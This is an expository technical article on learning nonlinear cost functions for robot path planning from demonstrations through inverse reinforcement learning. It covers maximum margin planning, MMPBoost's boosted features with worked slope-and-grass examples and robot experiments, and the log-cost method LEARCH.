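# Nonlinear rewards in inverse reinforcement learning: functional-gradient boosting and automatic feature construction

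## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what a linear reward cannot express

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out a reward from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that attaches a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of an expert's behaviour and searches for a reward function under which the expert's choices look good. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in control theory in 1964 and solved it for simple linear systems. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended it to the general decision problems of reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

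Much of the later interest came from people who wanted to stop writing rewards by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave highway driving as their example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Although both of them could drive, neither felt able to specify how much weight each of these should have. Engineers usually adjust such weights until the behaviour is right. Mobile robots raise the same problem. Their perception software measures slope, vegetation and obstacles, but the route planner needs a single cost for each patch of ground, so somebody has to decide how to convert the measurements into a cost.

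Demonstrations replace that tuning, but most early IRL methods still needed a designer to list the reward's features in advance. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, so the algorithm only had to find the weights. The limits of this assumption are easiest to see in maximum margin planning, which was one of those methods and the starting point for the first boosted costs.

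### The inverse problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a robot crossing a field, each state might be a square cell of a map and each action a step to one of the eight neighbouring cells. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. When the outcome of every move is certain and the robot has a fixed start and goal, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a path. Robot planners usually work with costs, which are negative rewards, and look for the path with the smallest total cost.

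The designer describes each state-action pair with a list of numbers, the base features, such as the slope of a cell or its brightness in a satellite image. Let $F$ be the matrix whose columns are these lists. The vector $\mu$ holds the visitation counts of a path or policy, meaning how often it visits each state-action pair. For a path without loops, the entries are 1 along the path and 0 elsewhere. For a policy whose moves have random outcomes, they are expected numbers of visits. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, treats the counts as a flow, since as much must enter a state as leaves it, except at the start and the goal. If a vector $c$ holds the cost of every state-action pair, the total cost of a path is $c^\top\mu$, and planning means finding the permitted $\mu$ that minimizes this cost.

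Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an MDP without a reward and a set of demonstrations, which are paths shown by an expert, and tries to recover the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons the answer is never unique: a constant reward makes every policy optimal, rescaling a reward does not change which policies are optimal, and the expert may never have faced a choice that would distinguish two candidate rewards. The best behaviour also stays the same if each state is assigned a number that is subtracted from the reward on leaving the state and added on arriving there. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), without further assumptions, behaviour determines the reward only up to a term of this kind.

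### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assumed a linear reward, $w^\top f$, where $f$ is the feature list of a state and $w$ a list of weights. A policy then earns $w^\top F\mu$ in total. Everything that matters about the policy is in $F\mu$, its feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations and in which they discount later steps. Suppose a second policy has totals within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Then for any weights of length at most 1,

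$$|w^\top F\mu_E - w^\top F\mu| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|F\mu_E - F\mu\| \;\le\; \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's counts. The second policy does about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, and nobody needs to know what that reward is.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to $\varepsilon$. One of the listed policies, or a random mixture of them, then performs nearly as well as the expert, though the algorithm may not find the true weights. Abbeel and Ng also allowed for a true reward that is not quite linear. Performance can then fall further below the expert's by an amount at most proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and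 its linear approximation, so the guarantee weakens when the features approximate the true reward poorly.

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell objected to matching on practical grounds. Real experts do not act in the planner's simplified model and are rarely optimal even within it, so there is almost never an optimal policy that matches their feature totals, and the randomised policies that do match them can behave very differently from one another. If the reward is nonlinear, matching the totals does not even guarantee matching the expert's reward. Suppose one path crosses a cell of sloping grass and a cell of flat bare ground, while another crosses a cell of bare slope and a cell of flat grass. Both cover two cells, with one unit of slope and one of grass, so every linear reward on these features gives them the same value. A driver who worries about skidding on sloping grass would prefer the second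 path.

### Maximum margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) introduced MMP, a method that searches for a cost function under which an ordinary planner reproduces the expert's paths, rather than only their feature totals. It does not assume that the expert minimises any cost. The training data consist of $N$ examples, each with its own map, start, goal, feature table $F_i$ and demonstrated path $\mu_i$. The cost of a path $\mu$ on map $i$ is $w^\top F_i\mu$. Because a place affects the cost only through its features, weights learned on one map can be used on another.

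It would be too weak to ask only that the demonstrated path be the cheapest, since zero weights make every path equally cheap. MMP asks for a margin that depends on how wrong the alternative is. To measure wrongness, each example comes with a loss field $l_i$, a number for each state and action that grows with how bad it is to be there instead of on the demonstrated path. In the simplest version the field is 0 on the demonstrated path and 1 everywhere else, so the total $l_i^\top\mu$ counts the steps that a path takes off the demonstration. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich got somewhat better results from a smoothed field, which lets near misses count as nearly right. The margin constraint is then

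$$w^\top F_i\mu_i \;\le\; w^\top F_i\mu - l_i^\top\mu \qquad \text{for every path } \mu \text{ on map } i .$$

A path that hugs the demonstration need only be slightly more expensive than it. A path through different country must be much more expensive.

There is one such constraint for every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the map. But if the tightest constraint holds, they all hold, and the tightest one belongs to the path

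$$\mu_i^* = \arg\min_{\mu}\,(w^\top F_i - l_i^\top)\,\mu .$$

Loss-augmented planning subtracts the loss field from the cost map and runs an ordinary planner on the result. During training, this lowers the cost of wrong paths. If the planner still returns the demonstrated path, the cost function has some room for error when the loss field is no longer subtracted.

The constraints alone do not settle the weights. Doubling $w$ doubles every gap between path costs, so a cost function that ranks the demonstrated path first by a hair could meet any margin just by growing, and MMP therefore penalises large weights. Nor need there be any weights that satisfy every constraint, since experts slip and features leave things out, so MMP permits violations at a price. Putting both into one formula gives the MMP objective,

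$$R(w) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w^\top F_i\mu_i - \min_{\mu}\,(w^\top F_i - l_i^\top)\,\mu\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

in which $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between small violations and small weights. Each term in the sum is the amount by which example $i$ misses its margin. It is never negative, because the demonstrated path is itself one of the candidates in the minimum and carries no loss.

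The same term is also an upper bound on the error $l_i^\top\hat\mu$, where $\hat\mu$ is the path that the planner picks on the plain cost map, without the handicap. The minimum in the formula is at most $w^\top F_i\hat\mu - l_i^\top\hat\mu$, and $\hat\mu$ costs no more than the demonstrated path, so the term is at least $l_i^\top\hat\mu$. Lowering $R$ therefore lowers an upper bound on how far the planner strays from the demonstrated paths on the training maps.

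$R$ is convex, so it has no false valleys, but it has kinks wherever the minimising path switches from one route to another. At a kink there is no single gradient, and the subgradient method uses any one of the slopes that meet there. With $\mu_i^*$ held fixed, the term for example $i$ is linear in $w$ and its slope can be read off:

$$\nabla R(w) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,(\mu_i - \mu_i^*) + \lambda w .$$

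The data affect the subgradient only through the difference in visitation counts between the demonstrated path and the loss-augmented path, and $F_i$ maps this difference to features. The counts cancel where the two paths coincide. A step against the subgradient lowers the weight of features that occur more often on the demonstrated path than on the loss-augmented path, and raises the weight of features that occur less often.

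Each round of training thus needs one run of the planner per example and some addition. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich also wrote MMP as a quadratic program that a standard solver could solve exactly. But the program grows with every state and action on every map, and they found that many route-planning problems that the subgradient method solves quickly would be too big even to write down in that form. The subgradient method is guaranteed to converge to the minimum if its steps shrink at a suitable rate.

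One repair remains after each step. Fast route-finders such as A*, which steers its search with an estimate of the cost still to come, need every cost to be strictly positive. If a cell had a negative cost, a planner could gain by going round in circles. MMP therefore restricts $w$ to the set $W$ of weights for which every state and action in the examples costs at least some fixed positive amount, and projects back onto that set whenever a step leaves it:

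$$w_{t+1} = P_W\big(w_t - \alpha_t \nabla R(w_t)\big),$$

with $\alpha_t$ the step size. In practice the projection is approximate. The program finds the cell that breaks the rule worst, moves $w$ the shortest distance that mends it, and repeats.

Small tests in 2006 showed that MMP could learn different behaviours on the same map. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich trained it on a satellite image, once with a single path that followed a road and once with a single path that stayed among trees. On another part of the map, A* with the learned costs followed the road after the first training run and stayed among the trees after the second. In a second test, the features came from a laser scan taken by helicopter, and the learned paths avoided buildings and grass and mostly stuck to roads. They compared MMP there with a classifier that predicted the expert's next move directly. The classifier was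 right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its moves still produced poor paths. A regression on regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost produced maps that looked sensible but led to noticeably worse plans than MMP's. The evidence is limited to pictures of typical results and a plot of held-out loss.

MMP learned the weights in these tests, but people had prepared the features. They had sorted the satellite image into five colour classes and added smoothed copies of each, so that a cell's features included some information about its neighbours.

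### Slope and grass

Suppose that a robot's map records two yes-or-no base features for each cell, slope and grass. There are four terrain types, and an expert makes three choices between routes:

- (A) five cells of flat bare ground rather than one cell of sloping grass;
- (B) three cells of flat grass rather than four cells of flat bare ground;
- (C) three cells of bare slope rather than four cells of flat bare ground.

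Nothing here is eccentric. Grass is fine and slopes are fine, but wheels slip on grass that slopes. A linear cost has a weight $s$ for slope, a weight $g$ for grass and a constant $b$ for every cell:

| Terrain | Slope | Grass | Linear cost of a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bare ground | 0 | 0 | $b$ |
| Flat grass | 0 | 1 | $b+g$ |
| Bare slope | 1 | 0 | $b+s$ |
| Sloping grass | 1 | 1 | $b+s+g$ |

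Without the constant, flat bare ground would have zero cost, which the planner does not allow. The constant can also change which route is best, because the routes here differ in length. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel choices, cautions that adding a constant to a reward is harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. The linear cost fails even with the constant included.

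Choice B requires $3(b+g)\le 4b$, which means $g\le b/3$. Choice C requires $3(b+s)\le 4b$, which means $s\le b/3$. Adding these up, sloping grass costs

$$b+s+g \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{3}\,b .$$

Choice A requires $5b\le b+s+g$, so sloping grass must cost at least 5 times as much as flat bare ground. It must also cost at most 5/3 times as much, and no positive $b$ satisfies both conditions. In a linear cost, the extra cost of sloping grass is the extra cost of slope plus the extra cost of grass, and two small extra costs cannot add up to a large one.

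The proof requires positive costs. If every cell cost zero, all routes would tie. Costs of −1 for flat bare ground, −2 for flat grass and for bare slope, and −3 for sloping grass fit all three choices exactly, but each extra step would then lower the total cost, so a planner would wander forever instead of heading for the goal.

Let the loss in MMP be 1 for each cell off the demonstrated route. While all three margins are violated, the terms in the objective are $5b-(b+s+g)+1$ for choice A, $3(b+g)-4b+4$ for B and $3(b+s)-4b+4$ for C. Their sum is $9+2(b+s+g)$, which is 9 plus twice the cost of sloping grass. The objective therefore falls as that cost falls, although choice A requires it to rise. Choice A pushes the weights of slope and grass up by one unit each, while B pushes grass down by three and C pushes slope down by three.

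If the lowest permitted cost is 0.1, then for any positive $\lambda$ the minimum lies at $b=0.1$ and $s=g=0$. All terrain then costs the same, so the planner takes the shortest route. This matches the expert on B and C, where the expert's route is shorter, but in A the planner drives straight across the sloping grass. If the data contained ten copies of choice A and $\lambda$ were small, the four terrain types would cost roughly 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.5, which gets A right but B and C wrong, so more data of the same kind only changes which choices the planner gets wrong.

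The designer can fix this by adding a feature by hand. The new feature, "slope and grass", is a conjunction that equals 1 only where both conditions hold, and it has its own weight. With a constant of 4, a weight of 17 on the conjunction and zero on everything else, sloping grass costs 21 and all other ground costs 4. These weights get every choice right with its full margin. In A, the expert's route costs 20 and the alternative costs 21, or 20 after subtracting its loss of 1. MMP needs no change, because the cost is still linear in the longer list of features.

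This works because the designer already knew that slope and grass interact, which is the sort of thing we wanted to learn from the demonstrations. Adding every possible conjunction as a feature is also impractical. A conjunction can require each binary feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so $n$ features give at most $3^n$ conjunctions, a bound that Choi and Kim also use in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ten features allow 59,049 conjunctions, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. One of Choi and Kim's tests, a simulated three-lane highway, has 31 binary features and so up to about 618 trillion conjunctions, though many of them can never be true (for example, a car has only one speed at a time). A few demonstrated paths are too little data to determine that many weights, and the features have to be computed and stored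 for every cell of every map.

Kernel methods, which work with a very large feature set without listing it, were available for MMP from the start. But Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues warned in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* that these methods can require extreme amounts of memory and computing time. The same group called the reliance on prespecified features "arguably the most restrictive assumption" in MMP and reported that choosing them well took substantial effort. They addressed this with boosting, which adds features one at a time, each learned from the current planning errors. Levine et al. (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built only the conjunctions that the expert's behaviour gave some reason to include.

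## Boosting new features into a cost function: MMPBoost

Ratliff and colleagues presented MMPBoost, a boosted version of MMP, in December 2006. It keeps MMP's objective, loss field and planner, and uses a simple classifier to learn each new feature. Boosting techniques build an accurate predictor by adding up many crude ones, known as weak learners. Treating boosting as gradient descent on a whole function helps explain why a classifier is suited to learning the features.

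### Gradient descent on a function

MMP takes subgradient steps on a list of weights. Boosting can take the same kind of step on the cost function $c$ itself, without first fixing a list of weights to describe it. Mason, Bartlett and colleagues showed in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent* that nearly all the voting methods of their day, including AdaBoost, were doing gradient descent on a function for some objective. Friedman (2001) developed the same view for regression in *Greedy Function Approximation*, with small trees as the weak learners.

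Suppose that the objective depends on $c$ only through its values at a finite set of points $x_1,\dots,x_k$:

$$J[c] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i\big(c(x_i)\big).$$

For a robot's cost function, each point is a list of base features, such as the slope and brightness of one cell. Friedman treats the value of $c$ at each point as a parameter in its own right, so the gradient is simply the list of derivatives $\phi_i'(c(x_i))$. To add this gradient to $c$, we have to write it as a function on the whole feature space, and that function consists of spikes:

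$$\nabla J[c] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i'\big(c(x_i)\big)\,\delta_{x_i}.$$

Here $\delta_x$ is the Dirac delta, an idealised spike at $x$ that is zero everywhere else. Integrating it against a function gives that function's value at $x$. Evaluating $c$ at $x$ is therefore a linear operation with gradient $\delta_x$, and the chain rule gives the functional gradient as a sum of these spikes.

A step along the spikes would teach the robot nothing useful. It would change the cost at exactly $k$ points in feature space, and a cell whose slope differed from a training cell's by a hundredth of a degree would keep its old cost. The remedy is to pick a weak learner $h$, a function defined everywhere, that agrees with the spikes as well as possible at the points where they exist. Let $r_i = -\phi_i'(c(x_i))$ be the change that the objective calls for at $x_i$, positive where the cost should rise. Adding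 a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $h$ to the cost gives, to first order,

$$J[c+\varepsilon h] \approx J[c] - \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i\,h(x_i),$$

so the best $h$ is the one with the largest sum on the right. Mason and colleagues call any procedure that looks for such an $h$ a weak learner, and they stop when the sum for the $h$ it returns is no longer positive.

Standard machine-learning software can do this search. Split each $r_i$ into a size $\alpha_i=|r_i|$ and a sign $y_i=\pm1$. If $h$ is a classifier that outputs only $+1$ or $-1$, the task is weighted classification:

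$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,y_i\,h(x_i).$$

Each point adds its weight to the sum if $h$ gets the sign right and subtracts it if not, so maximising the sum minimises the total weight of the misclassified points.

A regression tree outputs real numbers, and the first criterion breaks down there because doubling every output doubles the sum. Weighted least squares avoids this:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\big(y_i-h(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

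Since $y_i^2=1$, multiplying out the square shows that this is the same as maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i\,h(x_i)\;-\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,h(x_i)^2 .$$

The first term is the old criterion and the second penalises large outputs. For a classifier the second term is constant, so the old and new criteria choose the same $h$. For a tree, the best output in each leaf is the weighted average of the labels in that leaf, which is close to $+1$ or $-1$ where the labels agree and close to zero where they conflict.

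Mason and colleagues also proved that the procedure converges. If the objective is convex with a smoothly varying gradient, and the weak learner finds the best match in every round, any function the procedure settles on is a global minimum over all weighted sums of weak learners. Their theorem does not cover MMP because MMP's objective has kinks.

### The MMPBoost loop

MMP's objective carries over to a general cost function if the linear cost of a path gives way to the sum of $c$ along it. Ratliff and colleagues write out the gradient in *Learning to Search*. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the change it calls for is

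$$-\nabla R[c] = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{(s,a)}\big(\mu_i^{*\,sa}-\mu_i^{sa}\big)\,\delta_{f_i^{sa}},$$

where $f_i^{sa}$ is the base-feature list of state $s$ and action $a$ on map $i$, and $\mu_i^*$ is again the path that the planner chooses on the loss-augmented map. There is an upward spike for every cell on that path and a downward spike for every cell on the demonstrated path. Where the paths coincide, the spikes cancel. If no path visits a cell twice, all the remaining weights are equal, and projecting the gradient onto a weak learner is plain classification with two labels.

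MMPBoost turns this into a loop:

1. Train a linear cost on the current features with MMP. In the first round these are the base features.
2. Subtract the loss field from each training map and run the planner on the result.
3. Collect the base-feature lists of the cells on the planned paths and label them $+1$. Do the same for the demonstrated paths and label them $-1$.
4. Train a classifier or a small regression tree to predict the label from the base features.
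5. Apply it to every cell of every training map, add its output to each map's feature table as a new feature, and return to step 1.

In the slope-and-grass robot example, linear MMP gave all terrain the same cost when the lowest permitted cost was 0.1. On the loss-augmented maps, the planner then takes the wrong route in all three choices, crossing one cell of sloping grass in A and four cells of flat bare ground in each of B and C. Step 3 yields 20 labelled cells.

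| Terrain | Cells on planned paths (+1) | Cells on demonstrated paths (−1) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bare ground | 8 | 5 | +1 |
| Flat grass | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Bare slope | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Sloping grass | 1 | 0 | +1 |

A tree with four leaves can split on slope and then on grass and output the majority label in each leaf. Its output is $+1$ where slope and grass are both present or both absent, and $-1$ otherwise. No weighted sum of slope and grass can produce that pattern. Once the tree's output is added to the table as a feature, linear MMP can choose weights of 8.5 each for slope and grass, 4.25 for the new feature and a constant of −0.25. Sloping grass then costs 21 and everything else costs 4, just as they did with the designer's hand-added conjunction. One round of boosting is enough, although the tree's rule for sloping grass is based on a single cell.

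The return to step 1 matters in this example. If MMPBoost simply added the tree's output to the cost, it would raise the cost of flat bare ground along with sloping grass, and the planner would be more likely to take the wrong route in choice A. Friedman's boosting adds terms in this simpler way, leaving the earlier ones unchanged and searching only for the length of the new step. MMPBoost readjusts all the weights each time. It can even give the new feature a negative weight, so swapping the labels $+1$ and $-1$ would make no difference to the final cost.

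Readjusting the weights also keeps the costs positive. Linear MMP does this by projecting its weights back onto the permitted set, but a cost function that changes by whole trees has no short list of weights to project. MMPBoost freezes each tree after training, so the tree becomes one more feature column with a single weight, and MMP's projection works as before. The projection enforces the minimum cost only on cells in the training maps, so a cell on a new map could still fall below it.

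MMPBoost is slow because every boosting round includes a complete MMP training run, and each step of that run calls the planner for every example. Plain boosting would call the planner only once per example in each round. The feature tables also grow with each round. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues judged MMPBoost harder to implement and slower to converge than its successor, LEARCH, which keeps costs positive by boosting the logarithm of the cost.

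Another weakness is that the classifier in step 4 is trained only on the cells along two paths per example, so it can't distinguish a feature that happens to differ between those paths from one that the expert cares about. MMPBoost has no other mechanism for discarding distractor features, and Levine et al. later found that it barely improved on linear MMP in a simulated highway task with many such features.

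### Finding roads in a grey image

The first experiment tested how well MMPBoost worked with poor base features. A teacher drew paths between pairs of points on public overhead imagery, and the planner was A* moving between neighbouring cells in eight directions. The base features were the brightness of the greyscale image, five increasingly blurred copies of it, and a constant. Ratliff and colleagues used regression trees with 10 leaves as the weak learners. They trained on one area and tested on a similar area elsewhere.

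Linear MMP failed, and the best cost map it found was almost uniformly high, so the planner went nearly straight from start to goal. A linear cost function can assign high cost to dark cells or to bright cells, and the blurred copies let it compare a cell with its surroundings, but only through a weighted sum. A tree can test whether the brightness lies between two thresholds and add a test on the neighbourhood.

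With trees, the planner's paths on the test area came much closer to the teacher's, and the loss there was lower than for linear MMP. The first feature that MMPBoost learned was largely a road detector, although nobody had labelled any roads. The teacher's paths followed roads while the loss-augmented paths mostly ran elsewhere, so recognising roads was the easiest way to tell the two sets of cells apart. MMPBoost with these crude features also beat linear MMP with features hand-engineered for this kind of imagery. Ratliff and colleagues concluded that the method could in principle turn any overhead image into a cost map without feature engineering, but their evidence comes from one test area that resembles the training area.

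A later test makes it less clear that the trees were essential. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues again gave linear MMP only blurred copies of a greyscale satellite image, and it again produced nearly straight paths. But a weighted sum of the same features, passed through an exponential function, reproduced the expert's behaviour well on new terrain after six iterations. Linear MMP therefore struggled with these images at least partly because it could assign only a narrow range of costs, which a designer can widen without learning new features.

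### Driving off-road

The second experiment used a large outdoor robot that already planned long-distance routes from overhead imagery. It still needed a cost function for the ground immediately around it, where its own sensors could detect obstacles that the imagery had missed. The robot carried laser scanners and colour and near-infrared cameras. For each cell of a local map, its software computed base features such as the height and slope of the ground, the average colour, and the density of laser returns at different heights above the ground.

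An experienced operator gave the demonstrations by driving the robot by remote control for several kilometres over difficult terrain. These were harder to interpret than paths drawn on a picture because the operator usually stood behind the robot and to one side, saw the scene with his own eyes, and knew the area. He also kept revising his plan as he saw more, so a log of the robot's path does not record where he meant to go at each moment.

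Ratliff and colleagues cut the recording into short examples. They assumed that the next 10 metres the robot drove were what the operator intended at that moment, and counted loss only on that stretch. To make the assumption more plausible, the operator tried to react to unexpected obstacles, such as vehicles placed in the robot's way, only when they were about 10 metres away. The long-distance planner supplied the cost of reaching the final goal from each point on the edge of the 10-metre area, and the local planner chose the exit point that minimised the total cost. Without those costs from the long-distance planner, MMPBoost might have attributed a turn towards the goal to the appearance of the ground.

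This procedure gave 301 examples. The benchmark was the robot's existing cost function, which people had tuned for many hours over weeks of field tests. MMPBoost started from the same system's feature maps. After a few boosting rounds with eight-leaf classification trees, the learned costs produced planned paths with clearly lower average loss than the engineered costs did. In one example, where a narrow path led through trees, the engineered costs sent the robot on a short cut into dense woods, while the learned costs kept it on the path, as the operator had.

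Ratliff and colleagues mention no held-out examples in this experiment. If the loss they report is the training loss, it shows that MMPBoost could fit the operator's choices but not how well it would do on new examples. The comparison also favours MMPBoost, which was trained to match this operator's paths, while the engineers had tuned their system for good driving in general. A robot can drive well without taking the operator's exact route. Even so, MMPBoost matched weeks of expert tuning after a few rounds of training on logged driving, which was a strong practical argument for the method.

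### A learned heuristic for footstep planning

No human demonstrated anything in the third experiment. The expert was a slow planner, and MMPBoost trained a fast one to imitate it.

A footstep planner for a legged robot searches for a sequence of safe steps over rough ground. It finds good sequences, but it considers so many foot positions that it is often too slow to replan while the robot walks. Its speed depends largely on the heuristic, A*'s estimate of the remaining cost. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan, but with a poorly informed heuristic it may explore many dead ends first. With a well-informed heuristic that sometimes overestimates, A* can find a nearly optimal plan much sooner.

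One earlier approach took the estimate from a simple two-dimensional planner, which treats the robot as a point moving over a cost map. This works well, but someone has to tune the cost map by hand. Ratliff and colleagues instead ran the footstep planner on randomly generated height maps and recorded the path of the robot's body. They then used MMPBoost, with 10-leaf regression trees, to learn a cost map on which the two-dimensional planner would follow the same paths. On new terrain, the learned costs were low in the middle of flat platforms, higher towards their edges, and low along narrow channels through difficult ground.

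They tested the resulting heuristic on HRP-2, a humanoid, and LittleDog, a small four-legged robot. They compared it with two baselines, the straight-line distance to the goal and a two-dimensional planner with a hand-engineered cost map. They searched with the heuristic unchanged, with it multiplied by about 2.5 (the usual practice for these planners), and with best-first search, which follows the heuristic alone. The table gives the mean of each measure, with its standard deviation in brackets. A positive cost difference means that the learned heuristic led to a higher-cost plan, roughly one with more steps. The speed-up is the number of nodes searched with the baseline divided by the number searched with the learned heuristic.

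| Robot and search | Rival heuristic | Cost difference | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, not inflated | Straight line | 0.91 (10.08) | 123.39 (270.97) |
| Biped, not inflated | Engineered | −0.69 (6.7) | 20.31 (33.11) |
| Biped, inflated | Straight line | 9.82 (11.78) | 10.55 (17.51) |
| Biped, inflated | Engineered | 2.55 (6.82) | 11.26 (32.07) |
| Biped, best-first | Straight line | −609.66 (5315.03) | 272.99 (1601.62) |
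| Biped, best-first | Engineered | 3.42 (37.97) | 6.4 (17.85) |
| Quadruped, inflated | Straight line | 3.69 (7.39) | 2.19 (2.24) |
| Quadruped, inflated | Engineered | −4.34 (8.93) | 3.51 (4.11) |

The mean speed-ups are large, but in every row the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since speed-ups cannot be negative, this means that a few terrains with enormous gains pull the average up and the typical gain is much smaller. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the gain. For example, a search that is ten times faster on one terrain and ten times slower on another has a mean speed-up of about 5. Ratliff and colleagues partly address these problems by reporting that the learned heuristic without inflation searched fewer nodes than either rival on all 90 held-out biped terrains. They report no comparably strong result for the other settings.

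In two biped settings, inflated search and best-first search, plans cost more on average with the learned heuristic than with the engineered one. If each of those rows summarises the same 90 terrains, the standard error of the mean is about 0.7 for inflated search and 4 for best-first search. The extra 2.55 for inflated search is then probably real, while the extra 3.42 for best-first search could easily be chance. In inflated search, which is the setting people normally use, the learned heuristic cut the average number of nodes searched by a factor of about 11 but gave slightly worse plans. The table does not show total costs, so it is hard to say how much worse in proportion.

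The difference of −609.66 in best-first search against the straight-line heuristic has a standard error of about 560 on the same assumption, so it probably reflects a few terrains on which the straight-line search performed very badly. That search often got stuck for long periods in places that were close to the goal but didn't lead to it.

Gains were smaller for the quadruped with inflated search. Ratliff and colleagues suggest that the direction the robot faces matters more in planning for four legs, and a planner that treats the robot as a point ignores direction. In best-first search, though, the quadruped's planner searched on average about 1,100 times fewer nodes than with straight-line distance. All these figures are node counts, so they exclude the time needed to compute the learned cost map and run the two-dimensional planner on it.

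## LEARCH: boosting the logarithm of the cost

LEARCH, short for "learning to search", keeps costs positive by boosting the logarithm of the cost and exponentiating the result. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell published it in 2009 as their preferred nonlinear method. It avoids the inner step that MMPBoost uses to keep costs positive, which is to rerun linear MMP, including its projections, every time it learns a new tree. Boosting the logarithm also favours cost functions with a few very high values, which Ratliff and colleagues thought suited robot planning better.

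### Why A* needs positive costs

A* keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the smallest total of cost so far plus the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. When a complete route has the smallest total, A* returns it and ignores the rest. This route is guaranteed to have the lowest cost only if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. The total for each unfinished route is then a lower bound on its final cost.

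A simple admissible heuristic multiplies the number of steps to the goal by the lowest cost on the map. If the lowest cost is 2 and the goal is 10 steps away, every route costs at least 20. If the lowest cost is zero, the estimate is zero everywhere and A* searches in all directions. With negative costs, a route could keep lowering its total by going round in circles, so there would be no lower bound.

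Adding a weak learner to a cost function can easily make the cost of some cells negative. One remedy is to raise every cost below a chosen floor to the floor value, but then the planner assigns all of those cells the same cost.

LEARCH writes the cost as $c(x)=e^{s(x)}$, where the log-cost $s$ can be any number. Each decrease of 0.69 in $s$ halves the cost, so the cost can approach zero but never reach it. It therefore stays positive for every possible list of base features, including those on maps the robot has never seen, whereas MMPBoost's projection covers only the training maps.

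LEARCH's cost has no fixed positive minimum, so the lowest cost on a map can become tiny, which makes the simple heuristic nearly useless. LEARCH also still subtracts the loss field during training, which can produce zero or negative costs on the loss-augmented map. For example, if every cell starts at a cost of 1 and the loss is 1 off the demonstrated path, every cell off the path has zero cost in the first round. An implementer has to scale the loss down or set a positive minimum for the augmented costs.

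### From exponentiated gradient descent to log-costs

Ordinary gradient descent solves a small minimisation problem at each step. It approximates the objective by a straight line with slope $g_t$ and adds a penalty for moving far from the current weights:

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\; g_t^\top(w-w_t)+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|w-w_t\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the familiar step $w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha g_t$. Exponentiated gradient descent, which Kivinen and Warmuth developed for linear predictors in 1997, measures distance differently. It replaces the squared distance with an unnormalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of positive numbers is from another:

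$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_{w}\; g_t^\top(w-w_t)+\frac1\alpha\sum_j\Big(w^j\log\frac{w^j}{w_t^j}-w^j+w_t^j\Big).$$

The derivative with respect to $w^j$ is $g_t^j+\frac1\alpha\log(w^j/w_t^j)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$w_{t+1}^j=w_t^j\,e^{-\alpha g_t^j}.$$

Each weight is now multiplied by a positive factor, so a positive weight stays positive. For small moves the divergence is roughly $(w^j-w_t^j)^2/(2w_t^j)$. A change of 1 is therefore penalized much less for a weight of 100 than for a weight of 1, so larger weights move in larger steps.

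To apply this to a function, Ratliff and colleagues let the value of the cost at each point of feature space play the part of one weight. If $g_t$ is the functional gradient at the current cost $c_t$, the update is

$$c_{t+1}(x)=c_t(x)\,e^{-\lambda_t g_t(x)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_{t+1}(x)=s_t(x)-\lambda_t\,g_t(x).$$

The LEARCH paper reaches its update by analogy and omits the formal derivation as too technical. The update adds a step to the log-cost, as in ordinary boosting, but $g_t$ is still the gradient with respect to the cost. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the log-cost would be $c_t(x)g_t(x)$, and LEARCH leaves out the factor $c_t(x)$.

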